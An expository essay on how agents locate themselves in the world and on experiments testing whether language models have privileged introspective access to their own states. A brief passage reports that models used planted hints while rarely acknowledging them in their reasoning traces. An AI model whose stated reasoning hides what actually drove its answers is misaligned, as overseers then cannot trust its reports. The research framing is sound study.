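The difference is therefore one of content, but only in the broad sense that it depends on what the belief is about. "I am the robot in aisle 3" has special content in a narrower sense. An inductor's sentences refer to its own program as they would to any other, by spelling out the program's definition. So the inductor can become nearly certain that this program gives shelf 14 a 70% chance of being empty without believing that it *is* that program.

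## How an agent finds out which part of the world it is

The belief that the inductor lacks matters when an agent has to act. Suppose an overhead camera in the warehouse shows that only robot 3 has a slipping wheel, and the warehouse computer tells all eight robots. They all now believe that robot 3's wheel slips. Only robot 3 should drive to the repair bay, and it has no reason to go unless it also believes that it is robot 3.

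### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, but Perry never caught up. Finally he realised that he was the shopper he was looking for, so he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart.

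Perry had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The belief that made him stop was "I am making a mess", and Perry argues that nothing can replace the word "I" in this explanation. "John Perry is making a mess" would make him stop only if he also believed that he was John Perry. A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in the store" has the same problem, and it might not even fit him. He could have forgotten that he had shaved and still be right that he was making a mess.

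Perry calls indexical beliefs "locating beliefs". Two lost campers may trust the same guidebook and agree about everything in it, yet disagree about which lake they are beside.

The philosopher David Lewis went further in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), where he imagined two gods who live in the same world. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows every proposition that is true of their world, but neither knows which of the two he is.

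Lewis defines a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so a god who knows every true proposition has narrowed the possibilities down to one world. He still has to find out which inhabitant of that world he is. Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes that shelf 14 is empty ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where shelf 14 is empty. A god who believes that he is on the tallest mountain ascribes to himself a property that one god has and the other lacks.

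These cases are good evidence that beliefs can have a special kind of content, but they are not evidence for a special mechanism. Lewis's gods can't tell which god they are because he has taken away the evidence they would need. He suggests that they may see every part of their world equally well, and so can't tell where they are looking from. If one of them decided to throw something and then saw a thunderbolt leave the coldest mountain, he would have a good clue. Perry had a clue too, because the trail thickened wherever he went.

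The warehouse robot can also work out who it is by Bayes' rule, as long as its hypotheses are about its position as well as about the warehouse. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/8 for being each of the eight robots. Its wheel counter and camera then disagree about how far it has travelled. If such a mismatch is again 80% likely with a slipping wheel and 5% likely without one, its probability of being robot 3 becomes

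$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{8} \times 0.80}{\tfrac{1}{8} \times 0.80 + \tfrac{7}{8} \times 0.05} \approx 70\%.$$

Only robot 3 has a bad wheel, so the probability that the robot is robot 3 is also the probability that its own wheel slips. The robot can therefore get from "that robot's wheel slips" to "my wheel slips" using ordinary evidence. This method fails if two robots always get the same readings, as does the robot's search for its own dot on the map.

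### Linking a world model to the senses

Each of the eight hypotheses connects the robot's readings to the sensors of a particular robot on the map. Rob Bensinger of MIRI calls a connection like this a bridge hypothesis and argues that an agent with a model of the world can't predict anything without one.

His example is an imaginary agent, Cai, which receives a sequence of colours in groups of four and has to predict the next group. With C for cyan, Y for yellow and M for magenta, the groups so far are CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY. Cai supposes that it is a black tile in the middle of a three-by-three grid, where every tile is black, white or grey and changes according to fixed laws. This is a model of a world, but it describes tiles, while Cai's data are colours.

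Cai therefore adds a bridge. It supposes that the four colours in a group come from the tiles below it, to its left, above it and to its right, and that cyan stands for black, yellow for white and magenta for grey. The first group, CYYM, then means that the tile below was black, the tiles to the left and above were white, and the tile to the right was grey. With this bridge, Cai can use the laws of the grid to predict colours.

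A different bridge, or connection between tiles and colours, can change what Cai should believe about the grid. Bensinger describes a second hypothesis with simpler laws but a more complicated bridge. It fits all the data so far but leads to a different prediction for the next group.

Cai can choose between such hypotheses in the usual way if it weighs each world model $W$ together with its bridge $B$:

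$$P(W, B \mid \text{data}) \propto P(W, B)\,P(\text{data} \mid W, B).$$

Suppose simpler pairs start with more weight, as in AIXI. If the first hypothesis takes 60 bits for the laws and 10 for the bridge, and the second takes 45 and 30, the totals are 70 and 75 bits, so the first starts with $2^5 = 32$ times the weight of the second. The length of the bridge has to count toward the total. Otherwise, Bensinger points out, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with an elaborate bridge from its atoms to everything Cai has ever perceived. But if Cai insisted on a very simple bridge, it would conclude that the world consists of objects just like its own sensations.

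A designer could instead supply the bridge as a fixed rule. Bensinger thinks this is dangerous, because designers don't know for certain how a machine's perceptions arise from its hardware, and the hardware may change. He also wants bridges to cover the machine's inner workings. A machine that examined its own chips under a microscope would see transistors at a positive or negative voltage. It would then have to work out which voltage corresponds to the 1s in its data and which to the 0s. People did something similar when they discovered that they think with the grey organ inside the skull.

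One reader of Bensinger's essay objected that an agent doesn't strictly need bridges, since it could use a model that predicts its sensations directly. That is correct if the agent only wants to predict its sensations. But to use the information that robot 3 has a bad wheel, it has to connect its sensations to a robot on the map.

### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI's programs already contain half of a bridge, because each program must output AIXI's percepts. A program that simulates the whole warehouse must therefore also pick out one robot's camera image. If it picks the wrong robot, it soon outputs the wrong image, and AIXI discards it. AIXI can also learn that one chassis turns left when AIXI issues the command "left".

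But AIXI can't learn that a computer inside the chassis chose the command, because the programs it uses to model the world treat its actions as coming from outside, and none of them can contain AIXI. Critics therefore worry that AIXI might drop an anvil on the computer that runs it.

In one forum debate, a participant argued that AIXI could get around this. Some of its programs simulate a robot whose computer runs a close approximation to AIXI, and these programs should predict well if AIXI really controls such a robot. His opponent replied that if the simulated computer moves the robot, AIXI's own actions have no effect in that simulation. Every action then looks equally good, so the program doesn't help AIXI choose. The first participant conceded that this was the barrier between AIXI and its environment.

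AIXI might still learn from experience to protect its hardware, depending on the threat. Suppose someone sometimes cuts its power for an hour. AIXI sees the warehouse clock jump from noon to one o'clock and finds that parcels have gone missing, which lowers its reward. It can learn to guard the power switch without knowing what the switch is connected to. Now suppose a second switch reverses its choices, so that it turns into walls. Its record shows that it turned towards a wall and then hit it, just as its programs would predict. Since none of those programs has to predict which way AIXI turns, it finds nothing wrong with the switch.

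Hutter has argued in conversation that AIXI would not drop the anvil, since people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly stayed alive. Others reply that those people could feel pain, and that people who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly. Engineers could give AIXI something like pain by lowering its reward whenever a damage sensor fires, without having to explain to it what its body is. This would teach it to avoid small knocks, and perhaps by extension anvils, but it still wouldn't notice a painless change to its program.

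With Hutter, Wyeth devised a variant, "hardened AIXI", to deal with changes of this kind. At every step it recalculates what it would have chosen at each earlier step, given what it had perceived. If its body did something else, it treats the difference as the work of the environment. Wyeth proved that when a process $f$ corrupts the agent's actions in an environment $\mu$, its expected reward is

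$$V_{\mu}^{\,f \circ \text{hardened AIXI}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\,\text{AIXI}},$$

where $\mu_f$ is an environment that has the corruption built into its rules. In other words, the agent does as well as AIXI would if it issued the commands from outside and something in the world sometimes altered them.

Engineers could use this to teach the agent that an anvil could crush its computer and why that matters. They could tamper harmlessly with the computer while the agent observed its body failing to do what it chose, until it learned that physical interference with the computer alters its actions. It could then infer that crushing the computer would alter them permanently. This part of the argument is informal, and it applies to a good approximation of AIXI, since nobody can build AIXI itself. The agent would then protect its computer, but it still couldn't represent the fact that it makes its choices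 there.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went to the opposite extreme with a model in which the agent is only a string of bits in the environment's memory. To Wyeth and Hutter, the model seems to include every problem an embedded agent could have, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it has so few assumptions.

### Machines that find their own bodies

A person who starts an unfamiliar video game can press a key and see which figure moves. In 2023, Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested this ability with simple games in which players had to work out which of several figures they controlled. The 124 human players were close to optimal at identifying their figure. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from their scores, were far from optimal, even though they can master much harder games.

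This counts against the view that every general learner will quickly find out which part of the world it is. But it doesn't show that people have a dedicated mechanism for doing so, since they may just be better at working out what causes what and at testing their guesses.

A robot called Nico used ordinary probabilities to work out which of the things it saw were part of itself. In 2009, Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati described how it compared three models of each object, in which the object was part of Nico, another living thing, or inanimate. If an object moves when the robot's motors run and stays still when they don't, the evidence favours the first model. Nico learned the details of the three models by moving its arm for four minutes. In 20 experiments, it then classified its reflection in a mirror as itself and the experimenter as another living thing. When a person deliberately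 copied its movements for a minute, Nico did not mistake the person for itself, as long as it had first seen the person move independently for five seconds.

Nico learned which objects were part of it but not how its body was put together. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported a robot in 2006 that could work this out. It had four legs, eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint and two sensors for tilt, but it did not know how its parts were attached to each other. It went through the following steps:

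1. It made an arbitrary movement and recorded the sensor readings.
2. It generated 15 candidate models of its body that might explain the readings.
3. It looked for a movement about which the candidates disagreed, made that movement, and used the result to improve them.
4. After 16 movements, it took the best model and used it to work out a way of walking.

If one candidate model of the robot's body predicts that a movement will tip the robot to the left and another predicts that it will tip to the right, a single reading from the tilt sensors counts against one of them. The robot found the correct structure more often when it chose movements for which the models made different predictions than when it moved at random. After the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model to fit the new readings and came up with a different gait.

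More recent robots have learned to model themselves from video. In 2022, Boyuan Chen, Lipson and colleagues put a robot arm inside a ring of five cameras and let it move freely for about three hours. It learned to predict which points in space the arm would occupy for any setting of its motors, with an error of about 1% of its workspace. In 2025, Sizhe Lester Li and colleagues trained a network on a few hours of video of robots carrying out random commands. From a single camera image, it estimates how each visible point $x$ will move if the motor commands change slightly:

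$$\Delta x \approx J(x)\,\Delta u.$$

Here $\Delta u$ is the change in the commands and $J(x)$ is a table of numbers that the network learns for each point. The method worked even for a soft, air-powered hand, which has no rigid joints whose angles an engineer could measure.

The equation suggests a simple but imperfect test for whether something is part of the robot, which is to check whether it moves with the commands. A finger does, but a wall doesn't, so $J$ is zero there. A parcel in the robot's grip also moves with the commands, though, and so does the robot's reflection. People can make similar mistakes about what belongs to their bodies. In 1998 Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen stroked a rubber hand in time with a participant's real hand, which was hidden from view, and many participants came to feel that the rubber hand was theirs.

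These robots are good evidence that an ordinary learner can discover its own body. However, the four-legged robot did not have to work out whose joint angles it was receiving, because its designers had connected only its own sensors.

### Does an agent need a label for itself?

Some people argue that an agent has to mark one object in its world model as itself, because even if it knew every physical fact about the universe, it would still need to know which sensors and motors in the model were its own. Others reply that its wiring already determines which ones are its own.

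Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, use the example of a robot called JP-B4 that is leaking oil. It has a rule that any leaking robot should go to the repair shop, and its program for getting a robot there is to find it, grab it and tow it. If the belief "I am leaking oil" somehow enters its memory, JP-B4 searches for a robot called "I" and probably reports that it can't find one. The program could instead first check whether the leaking robot's name is "JP-B4" and, if so, have JP-B4 drive itself to the shop. The belief "JP-B4 is leaking oil" would then have the right effect.

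On Anderson and Perlis's account, a name is the robot's name for itself because of its connection to the robot's motors. They require that the robot use the name to represent something, that the name represent the robot, and that any action the robot directs at the name's bearer in fact be directed at the robot. Perry's description of himself as a bearded philosopher fails the third condition, because if he had set out to stop the bearded philosopher, he would have gone on chasing someone else.

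The philosopher Ruth Millikan had already argued in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (2021) that the connection to action is what matters. She explains that the word "I" refers to different people depending on who says it, so a listener has to know who is speaking, but her inner name for herself always refers to Ruth Millikan. That name is special because she knows how to control that person directly. If she were locked in a cell and a guard told her that the switch to open it was under her left index finger, she would only have to press.

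Perry agrees that thought doesn't need a mental version of "I". His *On Knowing Who I Am* (2023) describes a soldier with amnesia who can't pick out his own name from a list. When a nurse brings him food, he still knows that he is hungry and whose mouth to put it in. A chicken that sees a kernel of corn in front of her can walk forward and peck. Another chicken in the same state would do the same and feed herself. Neither needs to know which chicken she is, because her eyes and beak belong to the same bird.

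The chickens and many robots support the view that wiring is enough. A joint sensor measures only the robot it is attached to, so the robot doesn't have to work out whose joint it is. Anderson and Perlis point out that if a robot also measures all distances from its own position, the object at the centre of its map is always the robot itself.

But wiring isn't enough for a robot that also uses information from elsewhere. Anderson and Perlis imagine two rescue robots that share all their perceptions. One is in the path of a train and has to run, and the other is near a tiger and has to keep still. If they pool their beliefs without recording which robot each belief is about, the first may stay on the track and the second may run from the tiger. The robots in the warehouse also need to label beliefs by robot, because news about robot 3 reaches all of them. Each robot's wiring determines which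 sensors it has, but the robot can't tell from the wiring which robot on the map has those sensors.

The wiring can also be wrong. Perry imagines a scientist who connects the nerves from one person's stomach to another person's brain, so that when the first person eats, the second feels full. JP-B4 automatically records readings from the joint sensors under its own name, and Anderson and Perlis say it does this whether or not its better judgement would agree. If an engineer swapped its cable with another robot's, JP-B4 would record the other robot's joint angles as its own. A robot that treated the connection as a bridge hypothesis could notice that the angles did not follow its commands and conclude that they belonged to another robot.

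Cai can doubt that it is the black tile, or that cyan stands for black, but even this robot can't use evidence to discover which colours it is supposed to predict, because the colours it receives are its evidence. A designer has to specify those colours beforehand by connecting an input to the learning program, and would have to do the same for a program that predicted only the weather.

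## Tests of privileged access in language models

Engineers train today's large language models to predict the next piece of text in a collection of writing, then train them further to be helpful assistants. They don't build in an introspection module, so if a model has privileged access to itself, general training must have produced that access. Language models are therefore a good test of whether self-observation needs a mechanism of its own.

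A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights, the stored numbers that determine these computations. A process called attention lets the model also use its activations for earlier tokens when it processes a new one. So it has a special channel when it answers a question about itself, like the warehouse robot's private log.

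But a model can describe its thoughts without using those data. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the training text contains demonstrations of introspection, which a model can imitate whether or not it examines anything inside itself.

### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

The standard test compares a model's predictions about itself with those of a second model that has learned from the same record of its behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran it in four steps:

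1. They gave a model many prompts and recorded simple properties of its answers, such as the second character.
2. They trained the model to predict these properties. A typical question asked it to suppose that it had received a certain prompt, and to name the second character of its output.
3. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first.
4. They tested both models on new sets of prompts.

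Binder and colleagues found that Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. If both models had only inferred their answers from the record of Llama's behaviour, GPT-4o should have done at least as well as Llama. They also trained a model to behave differently, and its predictions changed to match. A model that had memorised its old behaviour would have kept predicting it.

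The advantage was limited. For some properties, mostly those of longer answers, the models did no better than always guessing the most common behaviour. They had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. The training also did not clearly improve their performance on a separate set of questions about themselves and their circumstances.

### The same weights on both sides

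Binder and colleagues suggest that their models may simulate themselves. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the answer that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to prompt $x$, and let $g$ pick out a property of the answer, such as its second letter. The behaviour to predict is

$$g(f_\theta(x)).$$

A model with weights $\theta$ can compute $f_\theta(x)$ in its earlier layers and apply $g$ in its later ones, so it only has to learn that the question requires this. A second model with different weights $\varphi$ would naturally compute $g(f_\varphi(x))$, and it must learn from the record wherever the two models' answers differ. Suppose a prompt asks for an animal, the first model would say "giraffe", and the question is what the second letter of its answer would be. The first model can reach "i" without having seen a record of its animals, while the second might produce "elephant" and answer "l".

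Self-simulation would explain why the models failed on longer answers. A model produces a long answer one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it, and it probably can't simulate all those steps within the computation for a single token.

It would also mean that a model can predict its own behaviour better than outsiders can without any part of it monitoring another. Suppose someone asks the warehouse robot whether it would stop at a dimly lit shelf. The robot can feed an imagined image of the shelf to its steering program and report the result. A robot with a different steering program couldn't do this, even with a long log of the first robot's stops. The first robot has privileged access, but only because the same program produces both the behaviour and the prediction. If an engineer copied the program to the second robot, the advantage would disappear.

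For this reason, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separates two conditions. A report shows privileged access if it depends on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain. Introspection in a stronger sense also requires the model to represent something about its own representations, such as that it reached an answer by guessing. Self-simulation meets the first condition but need not meet the second. It resembles Evans's method of answering a question about one's own belief by looking at the world, since the model considers the prompt and not itself.

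### Outsiders that resemble the model

If shared weights explain the model's advantage, another model that closely resembles it should do almost as well. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, including pairs that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. The study did not train any of the models to predict itself.

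Their first experiment used pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. They measured a model's preference directly, from the probabilities it gives to the two sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and measured the preference in its answers. A model with access to its own knowledge of grammar should give answers that match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. Easy pairs can't show this difference because every model prefers the same sentence, so the researchers looked for it only in the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

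The models did well by both measures, but the measures often disagreed. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. The second experiment asked the models to pick the better next word in Wikipedia articles, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words, and gave the same result.

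The lack of an advantage over near-twins would not by itself rule out self-simulation, because a model that simulated itself perfectly would also agree closely with any model whose preferences were nearly the same. But a self-simulating model's answers would match its own probabilities closely, and in the grammar experiment the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. These models were evidently doing something else when they judged the sentences, perhaps applying what they had learned from texts about grammar.

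Song, Mahowald and Hu criticise *Looking Inward* for not controlling for how similar its models were. Llama may simply have habits that are hard for GPT-4o to learn. They also note that the models in *Looking Inward* needed training before they showed a clear effect. Both papers' results could be right. Without that training, a model may be able to simulate itself but not do so when asked about itself, and the training may teach it to.

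### A stricter definition

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers and the philosopher Harvey Lederman, proposes defining introspection as a process that yields information about a model's internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less.

Song and colleagues were responding to Comşa and Shanahan, who had counted it as introspection when a model correctly inferred its temperature from a sentence it had written. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model picks among likely tokens. Song and colleagues compare the model's inference to taking a sleeping man's temperature and showing him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly say that he has a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

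In one study, four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, were asked to write a factual, ordinary or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. In a second study, the models judged their own temperature no more accurately than they judged other models' temperatures, and no better than chance.

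This is good evidence that the models judged the sentence, but weak evidence about introspection in general, because the experiment tested them on something to which they had no special access. The system applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores for the next token, so the network has no internal trace of the setting, only the resulting words.

The definition is also stricter than the one used here, which limits an outsider to the public evidence. Anyone who can run Llama can find the second letter of a short answer by asking for the answer and looking at it, which takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict the letter. Read literally, the definition would therefore exclude this kind of self-simulation, even though Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged access.

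### Later comparisons between models

Variants of the test gave opposite results in 2026. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared a model's explanations of its own behaviour with explanations that other models gave after seeing its inputs and outputs. A predictor from an unrelated model family then used each explanation to predict what the first model would do. Self-explanations improved the predictions more, even when the other explainers were stronger models. Some of this advantage may come from a model's private reasoning before it answers, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in this way. The other explainers came from different model families, so the rest of the advantage could come from the self-explainer having the same weights as the model it explains.

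*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. The study trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how a model's behaviour would change if the prompt were different. Each model was trained on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. Training improved the predictions substantially, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the improvement came from the record of behaviour rather than from privileged access. Binder and colleagues' models similarly failed to predict the effect of hints, although a 2026 study by Li and colleagues did find privileged access in that setting.

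Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report privileged access in leading models without any special training. They gave models four kinds of task:

- predict a particular word of an answer before writing it;
- predict which side of an ethical dilemma one will favour after reasoning step by step;
- pick out which of several similar questions led to a given answer;
- write clues to a secret word, from which a fresh copy of the same model has to guess it.

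On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the other models had not learned from any record of the target model's behaviour. A model may have done better just because it has the same habits when it predicts as when it acts, which we would expect because it uses the same weights for both. The researchers also learned little from the clue game, because nearly every model guessed more than 90% of the words.

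The ethical dilemmas were the most ambitious task. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 and kept the 196 on which three models acting as judges disagreed most. For each dilemma they obtained the probabilities a model gave to the two options after reasoning, its immediate reaction, and its prediction, made without reasoning, of what it would conclude. They measured the distance between the reasoned probabilities $p$ and another set $q$ by

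$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero if the two are identical. In GPT 5.2 the prediction was much closer to the reasoned answer than the immediate reaction was. A model could achieve this just by being more hesitant, however. Suppose it gives option A 60% after reasoning and its immediate reaction is 95%. The distance is about 0.80 bits. A forecast of 50%, which contains no self-knowledge at all, is only 0.03 bits away.

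The researchers looked for a mechanism inside Qwen3-32B. The prediction and the immediate reaction diverged at layer 60, where the model's attention was more spread out during the prediction, a pattern they call "attention diffusion". Transplanting this pattern into the immediate-reaction run produced 23.9% of the shift between the two answers, so most of the shift has some other cause. They conjecture that diffuse attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model predicts its conclusion by analyzing the dilemma more thoroughly, without monitoring itself.

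Another experiment trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary labels. Afterwards, the model was better at answering questions like "What will my first word likely be?", though it had never trained on them. A model can answer that question correctly by producing the word itself, without knowing that the word is a prediction.

Models can also describe habits they acquired in training. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then said that their code was insecure. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the models may have learned from their original training text which descriptions go with such code. Plunkett and colleagues ruled out much of this kind of inference by training models to make decisions using randomly generated weights for each feature of an option. The models reported the weights accurately. But Singh and colleagues note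 that a model may store facts about its habits and recall them later, without observing its decisions as it makes them.

### Games that avoid self-reports

A model's written account of its reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook overview, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. It describes an experiment in which the correct answer to every example question was listed first. Models picked up the pattern and began to favour the first option. When researchers planted hints in a prompt, models used them but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces. The shoppers who chose a pair of stockings by its position on the table similarly left position out of their explanations.

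Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed a method from research on animals, which can't describe their thoughts but can decline a test when they are unsure. In his Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering a difficult question or passing it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. A model that can use its own confidence should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had already recorded how each model did on the same questions outside the game.

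Questions also contain public clues to their difficulty, so he controlled for topic, length, human ratings of difficulty and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He calculated a partial correlation between getting a question right beforehand and choosing to answer it, where 0 means no remaining connection and 1 a perfect one. Many of the 17 models showed a real connection on some question sets, but the highest correlation was 0.3. A more sensitive measure, based on how uncertain a model's token probabilities had been, reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

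Public clues often influenced the models' decisions to pass at least as much as confidence did. Several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised its team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets. Some of the weak results may reflect reluctance to delegate more than a lack of self-knowledge, since OpenAI's models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who had always been right.

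The controls may also have missed some clues. A better check would be whether another model's internal states predict the first model's mistakes as well as the first model's own states do. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) makes this comparison with trivia and mathematics questions. A model can also use its confidence without having a belief about it, as the warehouse robot does when it stops to check a shelf.

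In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman shows a model a question it has answered before, hides its answer, tells it that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To give a different answer, the model has to work out what it would have said. Because any change of wording can alter an answer, Ackerman compared this with a neutral version in which the first response had been "lost in transmission". Many models changed their answers more often when asked for a different one than in the neutral version, but even the best did so only about half as much as they should have.

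Models could also have changed their answers by choosing at random, choosing something implausible, or becoming more erratic. Ackerman found that most did better than chance on questions they had previously got wrong, and that they usually switched to their original second choice. On both question sets he analysed this way, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers in ways that none of these alternatives could explain. This is some of the best evidence that models can predict themselves without being trained to. It again fits self-simulation, because a model could work out its usual answer and then pick its second choice.

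### Monitoring beliefs

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can report the strength of their beliefs. They set up conflicts by telling Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B something false, for instance that the capital of France is New York, and then asking for the capital. As the model reasoned, they copied its activations into a separate run of the same model and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. They measured a belief's strength as the share of layers and steps from which they could recover it this way. If 60 of 200 attempts gave "Paris", the belief in Paris had a strength of 0.3.

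They then showed the model 30 questions, each labeled by whether one of the two beliefs had been weak, medium or strong, and asked it to label new questions. On factual questions, the models were right 42% to 54% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. On a harder task about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma scored 39% and 43%, and Llama scored barely above chance.

Singh and colleagues replied that the labels are predictable from the questions. They trained a simple classifier whose only input was two names, such as "France" and the false answer "Rome", in the form in which they enter the network. The classifier had no access to the layers where the conflict takes place, and its input didn't indicate that there was a conflict.

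| Model | Belief | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama | Correct answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama | False answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma | Correct answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma | False answer | 42% | 50% |

For example, a model may hold firmer beliefs about famous places than obscure ones, and anyone who knows which places are famous can then predict its beliefs. The classifier had more examples to learn from than the models did, so its result doesn't prove that the models used the names. But it shows that they could have reached their scores without observing themselves.

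Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had tried to rule out this possibility by altering Gemma's activations without changing the text. When they inserted a representation of the false answer, Gemma labelled its belief in that answer "strong" on 47% of questions, up from 17%. Singh and colleagues answer that if Gemma bases its labels on the names, inserting a representation of one of the names would also change the labels.

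Singh and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models predicted labels based on their own activations as they read sentences about right and wrong behaviour. Singh and colleagues replaced these labels with ones based on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the most common label. A model with general access to its activations could have learned the new labels, so the result is strong evidence against such access. It doesn't settle whether models can observe the few internal states that matter to them.

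### Injected concepts

An experimenter can make sure that the answer is not in the text by putting something directly into the network. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a Claude model's activations for a prompt written in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a comparison prompt. The difference is a vector $v$ that represents something like "all caps". He then added it to the activations $h$ at some layer while the model read an unrelated prompt:

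$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The prompt explained that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether the model detected one. After this injection, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and other Claude models did so less often. Lindsey says that models still usually fail, and that they may make up the further details they report, such as a thought feeling intense.

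He requires four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, that dependence can't run through the model's own written output, and the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. He doesn't claim to have demonstrated the last directly. His indirect evidence is that the model answered a yes-or-no question. A push towards the word "shouting" could make the model say that word, but it is less clear why it would make the model say "yes".

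Lindsey also inserted replies that models hadn't generated. When he inserted the word "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its judgment of whether the word was its own seems to have depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. The robot faces the same kind of problem when it has to tell its own turns from a push, and the model appears to have partly solved it without anyone labelling its actions.

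Other researchers have found similar effects in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) examined the models' answers and the probabilities of possible answers, and found signs of detection in Qwen-32B and Llama-70B. The signal weakened in the final layers, so a model's answers may show less detection than its earlier layers do. The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. Adding information about introspection improved Qwen-32B's accuracy but lowered Llama-70B's from 75.2% to 37.9%.

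Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they found that open models often detected an injection but made up the concept, which suggests that detecting an anomaly and naming it are separate processes.

Singh and colleagues tested how specific the detection is by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with few false alarms on ordinary prompts. But when the models could choose only between "injection" and "no injection", they often reported an injection in the gaslight condition too. When the researchers added a third option for manipulation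 through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen tended to report nothing.

These models probably detect that something is unusual without separately sensing that someone has altered their activations. That is still privileged access in the sense used here, because an outsider who saw only the prompt could not tell when an injection had occurred. Singh and colleagues accept this, and also acknowledge that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, as a person may notice an odd mood without knowing its cause. They could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, which had the strongest results. Their findings may also not hold for models released since, because both Lindsey and Ackerman found that newer and more capable models tended to do better.

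### Whether a separate circuit exists

Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that a network could use to detect injections, which is to report tampering whenever the overall size of its activations passes a threshold. The rule would be reliable and would depend on the network's internal state, but it wouldn't represent that state as a thought. They compare genuine self-monitoring to a computer program that can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory as well as use them. Both mechanisms could lead to the same answers, so researchers have to look at how a network produces its answers to tell which mechanism it has.

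The findings suggest several narrow mechanisms more than a single inner monitor. In Opus 4 and 4.1, two of the abilities Lindsey tested were most sensitive to changes about two-thirds of the way through the network, but disowning an inserted word depended most on an earlier layer. In open models, detecting a concept and naming it also seem to be separate abilities.

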